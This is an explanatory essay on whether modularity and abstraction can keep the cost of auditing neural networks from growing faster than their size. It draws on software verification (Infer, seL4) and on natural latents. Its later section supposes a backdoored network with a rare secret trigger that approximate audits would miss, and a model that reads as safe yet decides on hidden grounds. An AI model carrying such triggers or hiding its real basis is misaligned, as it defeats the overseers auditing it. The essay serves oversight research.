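# Modularity and abstraction as ways to keep the cost of auditing AI systems below their growth in size

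## What an audit costs and how the cost grows with size

Modularity means dividing a system into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. Abstraction means replacing a part with a shorter description that keeps only what matters to the rest of the system. Engineers use both when a program or machine is too big for anyone to understand as a whole. They check each part against a short statement of what it has to do, then reason from those statements without considering how the parts work inside. Some AI safety researchers hope to examine neural networks in the same way. The largest networks contain many billions of numbers, none of them chosen by hand.

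An audit examines a system to justify a stated claim about it, for instance that it never helps a user write malware. Audit cost is the human time and computation needed to reach a fixed level of assurance, though some researchers measure it by the length of a proof. The level must be fixed because an auditor could otherwise spend the same week on a system ten times larger and be less sure of the result. System size is the number of parts to account for, such as lines of code in a program or neurons or parameters in a network.

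Suppose that auditing 1,000 parts takes 100 hours. If auditing 2,000 parts takes 200 hours, the time grows linearly with size. If it takes 400 hours, the growth is quadratic, which is one kind of superlinear growth. If it takes less than 200 hours, and each further doubling of the system also less than doubles the time, the growth is sublinear. The growth rate doesn't depend on the time per part, so an audit that takes a year per neuron is linear but too slow to be useful.

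### What a neural network consists of

A neural network is a large calculation built out of small identical steps called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Language models also contain attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another.

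The network's parameters are its weights and a few other learned numbers. Training adjusts them little by little until the outputs are good. After that they stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design the training process and don't need to understand what it produces. Their paper, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reviews the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains for lay readers that whoever has the computer can still see all the neurons, all the connections and which neurons activate on a given question. An auditor of a neural network therefore has complete access but almost no understanding, roughly the reverse of an accountant's position.

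Researchers look inside the network for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out a recognisable task. Many individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes neurons a less useful starting point than they might seem.

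Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into decomposing the network, describing what each component does, and validating the descriptions. Researchers commonly validate a description by ablation. They switch the component off, often by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and see which behaviours change. If switching off a supposed French detector leaves the model's French intact, either the description or the decomposition was wrong.

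If ablating a model's French detector has no effect, the model may have a second one. Ablating 1,000 components one at a time takes 1,000 experiments, and these will miss any function that two components can each perform alone. Finding such pairs requires ablating components two at a time, which takes 499,500 experiments. Testing every triple takes about 166 million. Most of the work comes from the possible interactions among components, and structure can help reduce it.

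### How structure changes the cost

Suppose an auditor wants to be sure that no combination of settings in a system of forty on/off switches does harm. Without knowing the system's structure, the auditor has to consider all 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion.

Now suppose that the switches form eight independent modules of five. Each module has 32 states, so there are 256 module states in all. Each module still affects the rest of the system through an interface, a limited set of channels. If each interface exposes a single bit, there are also 2⁸ = 256 combinations of exposed bits to consider, which brings the whole audit to 512 cases.

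Nearly all of the reduction in combinations comes from the narrow interface. If each module exposed all five of its switches, there would again be 1.1 trillion combinations to check, despite the division into modules. The single bit must also capture everything about the five switches that affects the rest of the system.

Doubling the example system to eighty switches gives sixteen modules. These have only 512 module states in total, but their sixteen exposed bits have 65,536 combinations. Dividing the system again reduces that number. Suppose the modules are split into two groups of eight and each group exposes one bit. The audit then covers 512 module states, 256 combinations within each group and 4 combinations across the two groups, for a total of 1,028 cases. That is about twice as many as before the system doubled, whereas a search through all joint states would have grown about a trillionfold.

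In practice, the cost of an audit often grows more slowly than exponentially. If an auditor only needs to check every part against every other part, auditing n parts takes n² checks. If the system is divided into n/m modules of a fixed size m, each module takes m² checks, so the total is nm. Since m stays the same as the system grows, the total grows linearly with n. For 1,000 parts in modules of ten, it falls from 1,000,000 checks to 10,000.

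That figure leaves out the checks between modules. If every module might affect every other, there are (n/m)² of those checks, and the total again grows quadratically, though with a smaller constant. A hierarchy avoids this. If the 100 modules are grouped by tens, checking the modules within each group against one another takes another 1,000 checks, and checking the ten groups against one another takes 100 more, for a total of 11,100. However large the system gets, the higher levels add only about a tenth to the number of checks within modules, provided that each level has a short description.

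Quadratic costs of this kind appear in current work on language models. Researchers who trace circuits often test the links between components with one experiment per candidate link, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) identifies these experiments as the dominant cost. Some methods instead learn which links to keep, but they need one adjustable number per candidate link, so the count grows with the square of the number of features. With 100,000 features, that is on the order of ten billion numbers. The paper aims to reduce the computation needed for the search, and we should expect more progress of this sort.

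### Why division alone gives linear cost at best

In both examples, modularity removed the work of checking interactions between modules, but an auditor, human or automated, still has to examine each module once. A hierarchy doesn't change this, since its upper levels add work on top of the bottom level's. Decomposition can reduce the work from exponential or quadratic to linear in the system's size, which is a large gain, but on its own it can't make the work grow more slowly than the system.

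Audit costs that grow linearly with the size of the system may be too expensive, for reasons Daniel Filan gave in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020). He proposed that developers should inspect a trained network before deploying it, to find out from its mechanisms whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. This requires what he calls mechanistic transparency, which means understanding the network's internal structure well enough to tell how it behaves on arbitrary inputs.

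Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, objected in the comments that the cost would be prohibitive. In the best case, where networks are "nice and modular", he expected the difficulty of understanding them to grow linearly with size, so the cost of understanding a model might keep pace with the cost of the model itself. He thought superlinear growth was more likely because he doubted that people could easily identify the modules, even where they exist. Filan accepted this and replied that it was why he was researching how to make networks modular and how to find their modules.

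Shah then restated his point more strongly, saying that even if the modularity research worked out perfectly and scaling was linear, a network that people understood might still cost 100 times as much as one that they didn't. Filan agreed that a factor of 100 would probably be too much, but he disputed whether it would be that high and whether it would last.

Filan suspected that the factor came from OpenAI's long study of a single image classifier, and argued that later efforts would be cheaper because they could build on that study. Shah answered that he had made the number up, and that an estimate from existing work would be far worse. He put the cost of training such a classifier at about $50. Understanding it had taken perhaps ten person-years at $250,000 each, or $2.5 million, which is 50,000 times the cost of training. Raising the training cost by a factor of two for researchers' time,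 another two for tuning and perhaps ten for collecting data still leaves a ratio above 1,000.

Filan also considered whether the factor would last. Training cost grows faster than linearly with the number of parameters, since a bigger network costs more per training step and needs more steps. From a published study of how language models improve with scale, he estimated that training cost rises with the number of parameters to the power of about 1.6, though he warned that one part of this estimate was not obvious to him. If he was right, a network with 100 times the parameters costs about 1,600 times as much to train, while an audit whose cost grows linearly costs 100 times as much. An audit that began at 100 times the price of training would then end at about six times. If the audit's cost grew quadratically, the ratio would rise from 100 to about 630.

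Shah granted that this was plausible but doubted that the ratio would fall, because he expected the difficulty of understanding to grow superlinearly. So they disagree about whether that difficulty grows with a larger or smaller exponent than the one for training. The growth rate also depends on how size is measured. Shah preferred to count parameters rather than neurons, and doubling the width of every layer doubles the neurons but roughly quadruples the parameters.

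The two also disagreed about how useful the modules would be. Shah expected every abstraction to leak, so that small errors in the descriptions would accumulate and hide real problems. Filan proposed retraining any module that departed from its description until it matched, hoping that the remaining errors would be unrelated to one another and would reduce performance somewhat without causing a catastrophe. Shah guessed that no good leak-free abstractions exist, in which case retraining wouldn't work very well.

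No single person understands a laptop down to the last gate, but Filan noted that it is enough for people to understand the sub-systems and how they combine. Shah agreed that a team that built a network module by module could understand it as laptop makers understand laptops. A network trained all at once is more like a laptop that fell out of the sky, but he thought that competitors who train this way would get ahead of the team building module by module.

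More recent evidence suggests that difficulty may not follow size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit across six language models and finds that the design of the attention heads predicts how tractable a circuit is better than parameter count does. In models where groups of heads share some components, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and broke cleanly under ablation, while in models of similar size where each head has its own, they were diffuse and hard to remove. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to design models that are easier to audit. However, the paper doesn't measure how fast auditing effort grows with size, and locating the circuit behind a known behaviour is a much smaller job than showing that a harmful behaviour never occurs.

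### Human time and computation

Shah's $2.5 million consisted entirely of salaries. This matters because AI systems can do a growing share of the work those salaries paid for. People studied the early circuits by hand, one attention head at a time, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, calls this infeasible for large models. Automated methods can take over much of the labour, but their reliability and completeness on the largest models are open questions, according to the survey.

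Cheaper labour lowers the cost per part, possibly by a very large factor, and might well answer the objection that understanding costs 100 times as much as training. But it doesn't change how fast the cost grows with size. If an audit needs a million experiments, an AI system that runs it also has to run a million, and the cost of a quadratic method still grows with the square of the audited system's size.

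Human time could grow far more slowly than the size of the system, even if computation grows in proportion to it. In a hierarchy with ten units to a group, a system of a million parts has six levels. A person who follows one claim from the top down to a single part reads about six sets of descriptions, and a system ten times larger adds only one more. But that person is trusting the AI systems that checked all the other branches. Filan's post includes the condition that no machine learning system should do the checking unless people have already made that system transparent and verified it. The total should include this work too, though an auditor who can reuse the same checker does it only once.

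### Routes below linear

For the total cost to grow more slowly than the system, an auditor has to leave some parts unexamined and have a good reason for doing so. Each of the four candidate reasons depends on an assumption about the system that may be false.

- **Identical parts.** If a thousand parts are copies of one design, the auditor can check the design once. Program checkers do this when they summarise a procedure and reuse the summary wherever the program calls it. The cost then grows with the number of distinct designs. Neural networks offer some repetition, since a language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, but training sets the weights themselves separately, and a bigger network has more of them.
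- **Relevant parts only.** A claim about whether a program leaks passwords may concern only the few modules that can reach the passwords. The auditor can skip the rest if the interfaces guarantee that the rest has no influence. Establishing this must itself be cheap, and a claim that a system *never* does something makes every part that could cause it relevant.
- **Changed parts only.** After one full audit, the next version needs new checks only where it differs and where the differences have effects. The first audit still costs the full amount. Ordinary software suits this well. Further training can shift every weight in a network a little, so an auditor would need some way to tell which shifts matter. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, hopes for something along these lines: in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC describes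 a technology that would follow a model's algorithms as training produces them. It doesn't exist yet.
- **Random sampling.** The auditor examines some parts at random and draws a conclusion about the rest.

Sampling is the only one of these whose cost can be independent of the system's size. Suppose that 1% of a system's parts are faulty, and that an auditor who looks at a faulty part will recognise it. Each randomly chosen part has a 0.99 chance of being sound, so the chance that 300 are all sound is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. If the auditor samples 300 parts and they are all sound, the auditor can say that a system with 1% faulty parts would have had only about a 5% chance of passing. This calculation doesn't depend on the total number of parts, so 300 samples are enough whether the system has ten thousand parts or ten billion.

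Sampling works very well for checking claims about averages, such as the claim that few parts of a system are defective, but poorly for checking claims that something never happens. If a system of a million parts contains one bad part, 300 samples have a 0.03% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor must examine 950,000 parts, and twice as many in a system twice the size.

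## How engineers check large systems part by part

Sampling can't rule out a single bad part, so engineers who have to show that a fault never occurs check every part and try to keep each check short. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, explained why this can help in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if the phone rings before he has finished, the watch falls to pieces. Hora joins parts into sub-assemblies of ten that hold together by themselves. Ten of these make a larger sub-assembly, and ten of the larger ones make a watch, so each watch takes 111 jobs of ten pieces each.

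Simon supposed that the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a piece. Hora then finishes about 90% of his ten-piece jobs, since 0.99^10 is about 0.90, while Tempus finishes one watch in about 23,000 attempts. Counting the lost work, a job of n pieces takes (0.99^−n − 1)/0.01 additions on average. Hora therefore needs 10.6 additions per job and about 1,170 for a whole watch. Tempus needs 2.3 million, which makes him about 2,000 times slower. Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000. For a watch of 10,000 parts, Hora would need ten times as many additions as before, and Tempus would need more than 10^45.

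When people check a system while others are changing it, each change interrupts them, as the watchmakers were interrupted. Any change sends them back to the start if they check the system as one piece, but if they check it in separate parts, they lose only their work on the part that changed. Though Hora builds in parts, his work still grows in proportion to the size of the watch.

Simon called a modular system "nearly decomposable". His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each containing cubicles with thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes therefore doesn't require any information about the other rooms, and predicting it over days requires only each room's average temperature, not a reading for every cubicle. These predictions are approximate because some heat always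 gets through the walls, and a weak interaction between parts may be enough to cause a rare failure.

Ten years later, the software engineer David Parnas asked how engineers should divide a program into modules. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The obvious design has separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. All of them work directly on the same stored text, so the programmer of each has to know how the characters are stored in memory. In the other design, one module handles storage, and the rest can access the text only by calling its functions, for instance to get the third letter of a given word.

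Parnas then went through the decisions that a programmer might later want to reverse. Changing how the characters are packed into memory would require changes to every module in the first design, but only one in the second. Under his principle of information hiding, each module should hide a decision that is likely to change. This also limits how much a checker has to read, because nobody needs to know how the text is stored to check the sorting. Both designs have modules, so an auditor learns little from knowing that a program is divided into them. The amount of auditing work depends on how much each module's code relies on the inner workings of the others.

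### Checking against a contract

A contract states what a module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees. Engineers use the assume-guarantee rule to combine contracts. If module M₁ guarantees P whenever its surroundings satisfy A, and module M₂ guarantees A, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P. Logicians write the first premise as ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and the second as ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, where "true" means M₂ needs no assumption. The conclusion is ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

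For example, a program might read a date and print the name of the month. A reader module turns the text into a month number, and a lookup module uses that number to pick a name from a table of twelve. The engineer wants to show that the program never reads outside the table, which could crash it or expose other data in memory. The lookup's contract assumes a number from 1 to 12 and guarantees a read inside the table. The reader's contract assumes nothing and guarantees that the reader either passes on a number from 1 to 12 or stops with an error. The engineer can check each module without looking at the other's code, and the lookup needs checking on only twelve inputs. If both checks succeed, the whole program never reads outside the table, because the reader guarantees what the lookup assumes.

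The contracts also show where a later mistake is. If a programmer rewrites the reader so that it counts months from 0 to 11, the reader fails its own check, and nobody has to inspect the lookup.

Circular contracts, where each module's guarantee relies on the other's, need more care. If two modules each copy the other's output, each satisfies the contract "if the other module never outputs 1, this one never does", yet both could output 1 forever. The reasoning becomes sound if both start at 0 and each copies the other's previous output, because then neither can be the first to output 1. Some properties of a whole system don't follow from contracts on its parts.

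### How Infer writes its own contracts

Large programs have many thousands of procedures, the named blocks of code that other code can call, and few companies would pay people to write a contract for each. Infer, a checker that Facebook (now Meta) runs on its own software, computes them automatically. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, worked out the method for mistakes in the use of memory, such as following a pointer that leads nowhere. (A pointer is a stored memory address.)

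In one of their examples, the contract for a procedure called merge requires two lists, x and y, in separate areas of memory and guarantees a single list at the end. Another procedure, p, receives y from its caller, creates a one-item list x, and calls merge on the two. The analysis of p starts with no assumptions. When it reaches the call, it has established that x is a list but nothing about y, so merge's requirement isn't met. It then infers the missing fact, that y is a list, and adds it to p's assumptions. The resulting contract, derived without looking at the code that calls p, is that p returns a list when given a list.

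Philosophers call this kind of inference, from a conclusion to a hypothesis that would support it, abduction. The "bi" refers to a second unknown, the memory that a call leaves alone. If p also creates a list z before calling merge, z stays as it was, because merge's contract doesn't mention it. At each call the analysis solves

A ∗ missing ⊢ G ∗ left over,

where A is what it has established so far, G is what the called procedure requires, ⊢ means "implies", and ∗ joins statements about separate areas of memory. Solving for the leftover part keeps contracts short, since each one has to describe only the memory that its procedure uses.

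The contracts are approximations. Suppose a call requires location y to hold the number 3, and the analysis has established only that location x does. The weakest assumption that would meet the requirement is that either y holds 3 or y and x are the same location. The algorithm adds only the assumption "y holds 3", because tracking many such alternatives would slow it down. Calcagno and colleagues report that this simplification did little harm in their experiments.

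A bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows how contracts make callers easier to check. One procedure computes a time but sometimes returns null, meaning no value, which it gets from several calls further down. A caller used the result without testing for null, which can crash the program. Infer found the bug by checking the caller against the procedure's contract, which lists null as a possible result. The Infer team reported this and 14 other bugs to OpenSSL, whose developers fixed them all.

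Because each result depends only on a procedure's code and the contracts of the procedures it calls, Infer can store the result and reuse it. After an edit, Infer reanalyses the procedures that changed, and it reanalyses their callers only if a contract also changed. By 2019 Facebook was running Infer on tens of millions of lines of code for its phone apps and servers. Checking one proposed change took about 15 minutes on average, while analysing a whole app could take more than an hour. Developers had resolved over 100,000 of the issues Infer reported since 2014.

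Facebook's other large checker, Zoncolan, follows untrusted data, such as text that a user types, to operations where it could do damage. It also summarises each procedure. It analysed all 100 million lines of the company's website code in under 30 minutes on one 24-core server, and it found 43% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected.

The human time needed to act on results depended on when they arrived. The Infer team first ran the tool overnight and assigned developers 20 to 30 issues, almost none of which they fixed. When the same analysis posted comments on changes still under review, developers fixed over 70% of the issues. They explained that during review they already had the relevant code in mind and didn't have to switch from another task.

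Neither Zoncolan nor Infer can show that a program has no bugs of a given kind. Facebook knew of about 11 security bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but didn't. Infer checks for data races, in which two threads of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. The team that built this check dropped the aim of proving that no data races exist because Android developers needed a usable tool sooner.

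### What compositional analysis gains and loses

A compositional analysis builds its result for a program from results for the parts. The alternative is to start from the main program and reanalyse each procedure for every situation in which it is called. If each procedure in a chain calls the next from two different places, the second may need analysing in two situations, the third in four, and the twentieth in about half a million.

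The *Intermediate report for WP6* from ADVENT, a European project on verifying systems software, directly compares an existing program analysis with a compositional version of it. The analysis works out which pointers can never lead to connected data. Ghila Castelnuovo and four colleagues wrote the compositional version and ran both on five Java programs with a limit of six hours. Size here is the number of bytecodes, the basic instructions that Java code compiles to.

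| Program | Bytecodes | Whole-program analysis | Compositional analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| grande2 | 13,724 | 1 second | 1.5 seconds |
| grande3 | 75,139 | 1 min 11 s | 2 min 4 s |
| antlr | 186,377 | 1 min 23 s | 46 seconds |
| weka | 223,291 | timed out | 3 min 34 s |
| bloat | 311,727 | timed out | under an hour |

The compositional version was slower on the two smallest programs because it has to compute summaries and then apply them. It was the only version to finish on the two largest, and it used less than 1 gigabyte of memory on them, while the other version had used at least 24 gigabytes when it ran out of time. The compositional version's running time didn't follow program size closely either. The program bloat is 1.4 times as big as weka but took at least nine times as long.

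A summary that holds for every caller can't depend on one caller's details, so Castelnuovo and colleagues made the analysis slightly less precise. When an instruction may link two pieces of data, their version always treats them as connected, even if the pointer is null and no link arises. This reduced precision by 2 to 5% on the three programs where both versions finished. On the other two, only their version finished, so the loss can't be measured.

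They also proved that, with this change, the compositional version gives exactly the same answers as an equally crude whole-program version. The proof depends on a mathematical property of the descriptions that the analysis uses. A closely related analysis, which works out which objects each variable may point to, lacks this property in the form they considered. They write that compositional analyses are rare in practice because they are hard to make precise enough. So analyzing a program part by part may work well for one question and badly for a similar one.

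### The cost of a full proof

Infer and Zoncolan check for particular kinds of mistake. Proving that a program does exactly what it should takes far more work. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers proved that the C code behaves only in ways that its specification allows.

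Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and that the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts the initial verification at about 20 person-years, including proof libraries that other projects can reuse. The blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) gives 11 person-years for seL4 alone. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving the 100 million lines that Zoncolan covers in half an hour would take about 130,000 person-years.

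The comparison is a little unfair, because the seL4 proof establishes much more. Klein and colleagues estimate that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as ordinary good engineering, but less than the strictest conventional certification. These costs are also for proofs written largely by people, and better automation would lower the cost per line.

The figure of 130,000 person-years assumes that effort grows linearly, but there is evidence that it grows faster. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results used to build a large proof, from seL4 and two other verification projects. The lemmas had about 215,000 lines of proof in total. The size of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved.

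This discussion depends on how size is defined. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) defines the size of a statement as the number of definitions needed to spell it out in full, counting the terms in the statement, the terms in their definitions, and so on, each only once. For example, suppose C means "not A or not B", where A has a size of 100, B has a size of 200, and the two share no terms. Then C has a size of 303, made up of 300 from A and B, plus "not", "or" and C itself. A one-line lemma that mentions the whole kernel is therefore a very large statement. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma, including every earlier lemma in the same project that it relies on.

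Matichuk fitted a quadratic curve relating statement size to proof size for each of six sets of lemmas, four of them from seL4. The curves explained 15% to 85% of the variation in proof size. The worst fit came from lemmas that mention large terms without needing their definitions. For example, "C or not C" is true whatever C means, but its statement has a size of 305. Leaving out terms whose definitions the proof never uses reduces that size to 2. With this correction, the curves explained roughly 70% to 94% of the variation. The corrected size can be calculated only after the proof is finished, so it is more useful for explaining proof size than for predicting it.

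The pattern doesn't hold for proofs in general. Klein and colleagues report that a later study of about 200 entries in a public archive of proofs found a good quadratic fit for only about 50, most of them related to software verification. The pattern appears in seL4 because much of the proof concerns invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must stay true at all times. Every feature has to preserve every invariant, and the features share data structures, so the work grows roughly with the number of features multiplied by the number of invariants.

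If proof size grows with the square of statement size, splitting a statement should make the total proof much shorter. At 0.04 × s² lines for a statement of size s, which is close to the rate for seL4's main invariants, a statement of size 1,000 needs a proof of 40,000 lines. Two separate statements of size 500 need 10,000 lines each, so the split halves the total. Splitting the statement into k equal parts divides the total by k.

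But the two halves will usually share some definitions, which count towards the size of both. If they share 200 of the 1,000 definitions, each has a size of 600 and the total is 28,800 lines. If they share 414, each has a size of 707 and the total is back at 40,000. The real break-even point is somewhat higher, because people need to write a lemma only once even if both halves use it. However, someone also has to prove that the two halves together imply the original statement, which adds to the total.

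microkerneldude makes the same argument for dividing a system into modules, with similar caveats, and then concludes that it wouldn't help with seL4. Almost everything in the kernel connects to almost everything else. The designers of a microkernel move whatever they can separate out into ordinary programs, and the kernel is what remains. The post adds that every supposedly simpler or more modular equivalent its author had seen gave up generality or speed.

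### When part-by-part checking saves work

Facebook's checkers and seL4 are near opposite ends of the range, and the difference between them comes down largely to four conditions.

The interfaces between parts have to be narrow. A procedure that takes one list and returns another gives its callers little to depend on. In seL4, however, features share data structures, so the interface between any two is almost as large as the features themselves.

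Something also has to enforce the interfaces. A contract that limits a module to one channel for affecting the rest of the system doesn't help if a bug lets the module write anywhere in memory. seL4 provides this enforcement, and the systems that run on it benefit from its proof. Boeing used it in an autonomous helicopter to separate the flight-critical software from a copy of Linux, a full operating system with millions of lines of unverified code. A team of professional attackers was given complete control of the Linux side and couldn't interfere with the rest. The guarantee has limits. For example, the proof doesn't cover information that leaks through the timing of operations.

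Reading contracts instead of code saves work only if the contracts are much shorter. Infer's contracts are short because they cover little besides the use of memory. The specification of the seL4 kernel describes all of its behaviour, and at 4,900 lines for 8,500 lines of code, it isn't much shorter. Klein and colleagues found that specifications of this kind grow in proportion to the code. They therefore prove broader properties about the specification itself, for instance that no program can change data without permission. Such properties are much shorter to state, and they were much easier to prove from the specification than from the code.

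Finally, inspection is much easier when the designer has planned for it. Facebook developed the programming language Hack partly so that tools could analyse its code more deeply. The helicopter's designers arranged its software so that the parts most open to attack were ones they had the resources to check thoroughly. A trained neural network has no such designer, so any boundaries in it that would help an auditor arise by chance or because the training process happens to favour them.

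### Which routes below linear engineers use

Ordinary software engineers keep the work of checking from growing as fast as the code mostly by checking only what has changed, so the time depends more on the edit than on the millions of lines around it. They also reuse checks, as Infer does with its contracts, and seL4's developers made the kernel general enough that the same proof serves a helicopter and many other devices. Enforced isolation also let engineers skip irrelevant parts of the helicopter's software, so nobody had to verify Linux. None of these projects relies on random sampling.

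The work of a first complete check grows at least in proportion to the size of the code. This hardly matters for Facebook, because Zoncolan does so little work per line that it can check as many as a trillion lines a day, counting repeated runs over the same code. Full proof takes so much work per line that even linear growth would make it impractical for most software, so engineers try to keep the part that needs it as small as seL4.

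## Abstractions that let an auditor ignore detail

Nobody writes contracts for the parts of a neural network, so an auditor who wants to check one part by part has to hope that short, accurate descriptions of the parts exist anyway. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has given a general reason to expect them. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away usually fits into a summary much smaller than the chunk. He also proposes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learners, including AI systems, settle on roughly the same ones.

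His standard example is a gas. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and listing the position and velocity of each would take more than 10²³ numbers. Yet the air's pressure is enough to predict how hard it will push on a piston, and its temperature is enough to predict whether it will melt butter. The other details stop mattering because the motion is chaotic. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the two molecules' velocities, so an observer who starts with even a tiny error soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. In a sealed, insulated container, collisions don't change the total energy or the number of molecules, which together with the volume determine the temperature and pressure. Any observer therefore ends up making predictions from the same few numbers.

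Learners with different aims may need the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Jenner and Chan, 2023), a review of Wentworth's research, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, as would an animal with almost any other goal. It can ignore the movements of each of the cat's hairs, because noise swamps their effects before they reach it.

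### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when one learner's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob each build a statistical model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Their models make identical predictions but may contain different latents, which are variables that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. Call Alice's latent A and Bob's B. The theorem uses two conditions, stated here for A.

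- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A). Once A is known, X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂.
- **Redundancy:** A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observation is enough to work out A.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

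Given any value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal A, so A is independent of itself. A quantity that is independent of itself can't vary, so A has only one possible value for each value of B.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, and the translation would then work only if A is a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so A must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

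Real cases are only approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ still share up to ε_med bits of information once B is known, and that up to ε_red bits of uncertainty about A remain after seeing either observation alone. Then

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Part of that uncertainty would remain even if X₁ were known too, and this part is at most ε_red. Seeing X₁ would resolve the rest. But X₂ already settles A to within ε_red bits, and X₁ and X₂ share at most ε_med bits beyond what B captures, so the rest is at most ε_med + ε_red.

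Suppose a die with an unknown bias is thrown 1,000 times. A single throw reveals almost nothing about the bias, so redundancy fails badly if each throw counts as a separate observation. Wentworth and Lorell treat the first 500 throws as X₁ and the second 500 as X₂. A die that lands on six 30% of the time will give about 150 sixes in each half, plus or minus 10 or so, while a fair die will give about 83. Either half is enough to tell these dice apart, so the redundancy condition holds. Mediation also holds. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees 150 sixes in the first half has a strong reason to expect about 150 in the second, but someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the second half from the first. The bias consists of five numbers (the chances of five faces, which determine the sixth), and anyone predicting later throws can use them in place of the whole record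 of 1,000.

Strictly, the natural latent is the bias rounded to a few percentage points, because nobody can recover the exact bias from 500 throws. Coarser rounding makes the value easier to recover from either half of the throws but leaves more of the dependence between the halves unexplained.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair, which are about 6% of the possibilities. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so ε_med is zero. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about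 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority.

Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be computed from either one alone and the observations are independent given that quantity. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, but they have no exact natural latent because no useful quantity can be computed exactly from the father's height and also from the son's.

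### What an auditor could gain from them

If two parts of a network have a natural latent between them, mediation means that an auditor who wants to predict one part from the other can read the latent and ignore everything else, as with the single exposed bit in the system of switches described earlier. If people's concepts account for the same dependence, the theorem guarantees that those concepts determine the network's latent, so the auditor can read it in familiar terms. An audit would then consist of reading a few summary variables at each boundary. If larger models used mostly the same concepts as smaller ones, auditors could reuse many of their descriptions, and the human time an audit takes might grow more slowly than model size.

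The approximate version is less useful for ruling out rare failures, because its errors are averages. For example, one part of a network might detect a secret trigger phrase that occurs in one input in a million, and another part might respond by doing something harmful. A summary that leaves out the trigger would miss only about 0.00002 bits of shared information, less than 1/2,000 of the error in the coin example. The auditor could test the summary on inputs where the trigger is common, but would need to know the trigger first.

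The concepts an audit is about must also have natural latents. This seems likely for temperature and trees. It is less certain for "harmful" and "deceptive", because human ideas about justice and wrongdoing may depend on social instincts and an evolutionary history that AI systems don't share.

Even if the latents exist, the auditor has to find them among the network's activations, and the theorem doesn't show how. The network's behaviour must also depend on them. A model could represent "this request is dangerous" in a form anyone can read, yet comply or refuse on some other basis.

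### Objections and Wentworth's replies

Lang, Jenner and Chan separate two claims that people often conflate: that many learners arrive at similar abstractions, and that redundant or conserved information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. The first could be true even if the second is false. They also point out that similar abstractions needn't be identical. One system might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only some weighted sum of the two. If every weighting were equally useful, there would be a continuous range of possible concepts and no reason for two learners to choose the same one.

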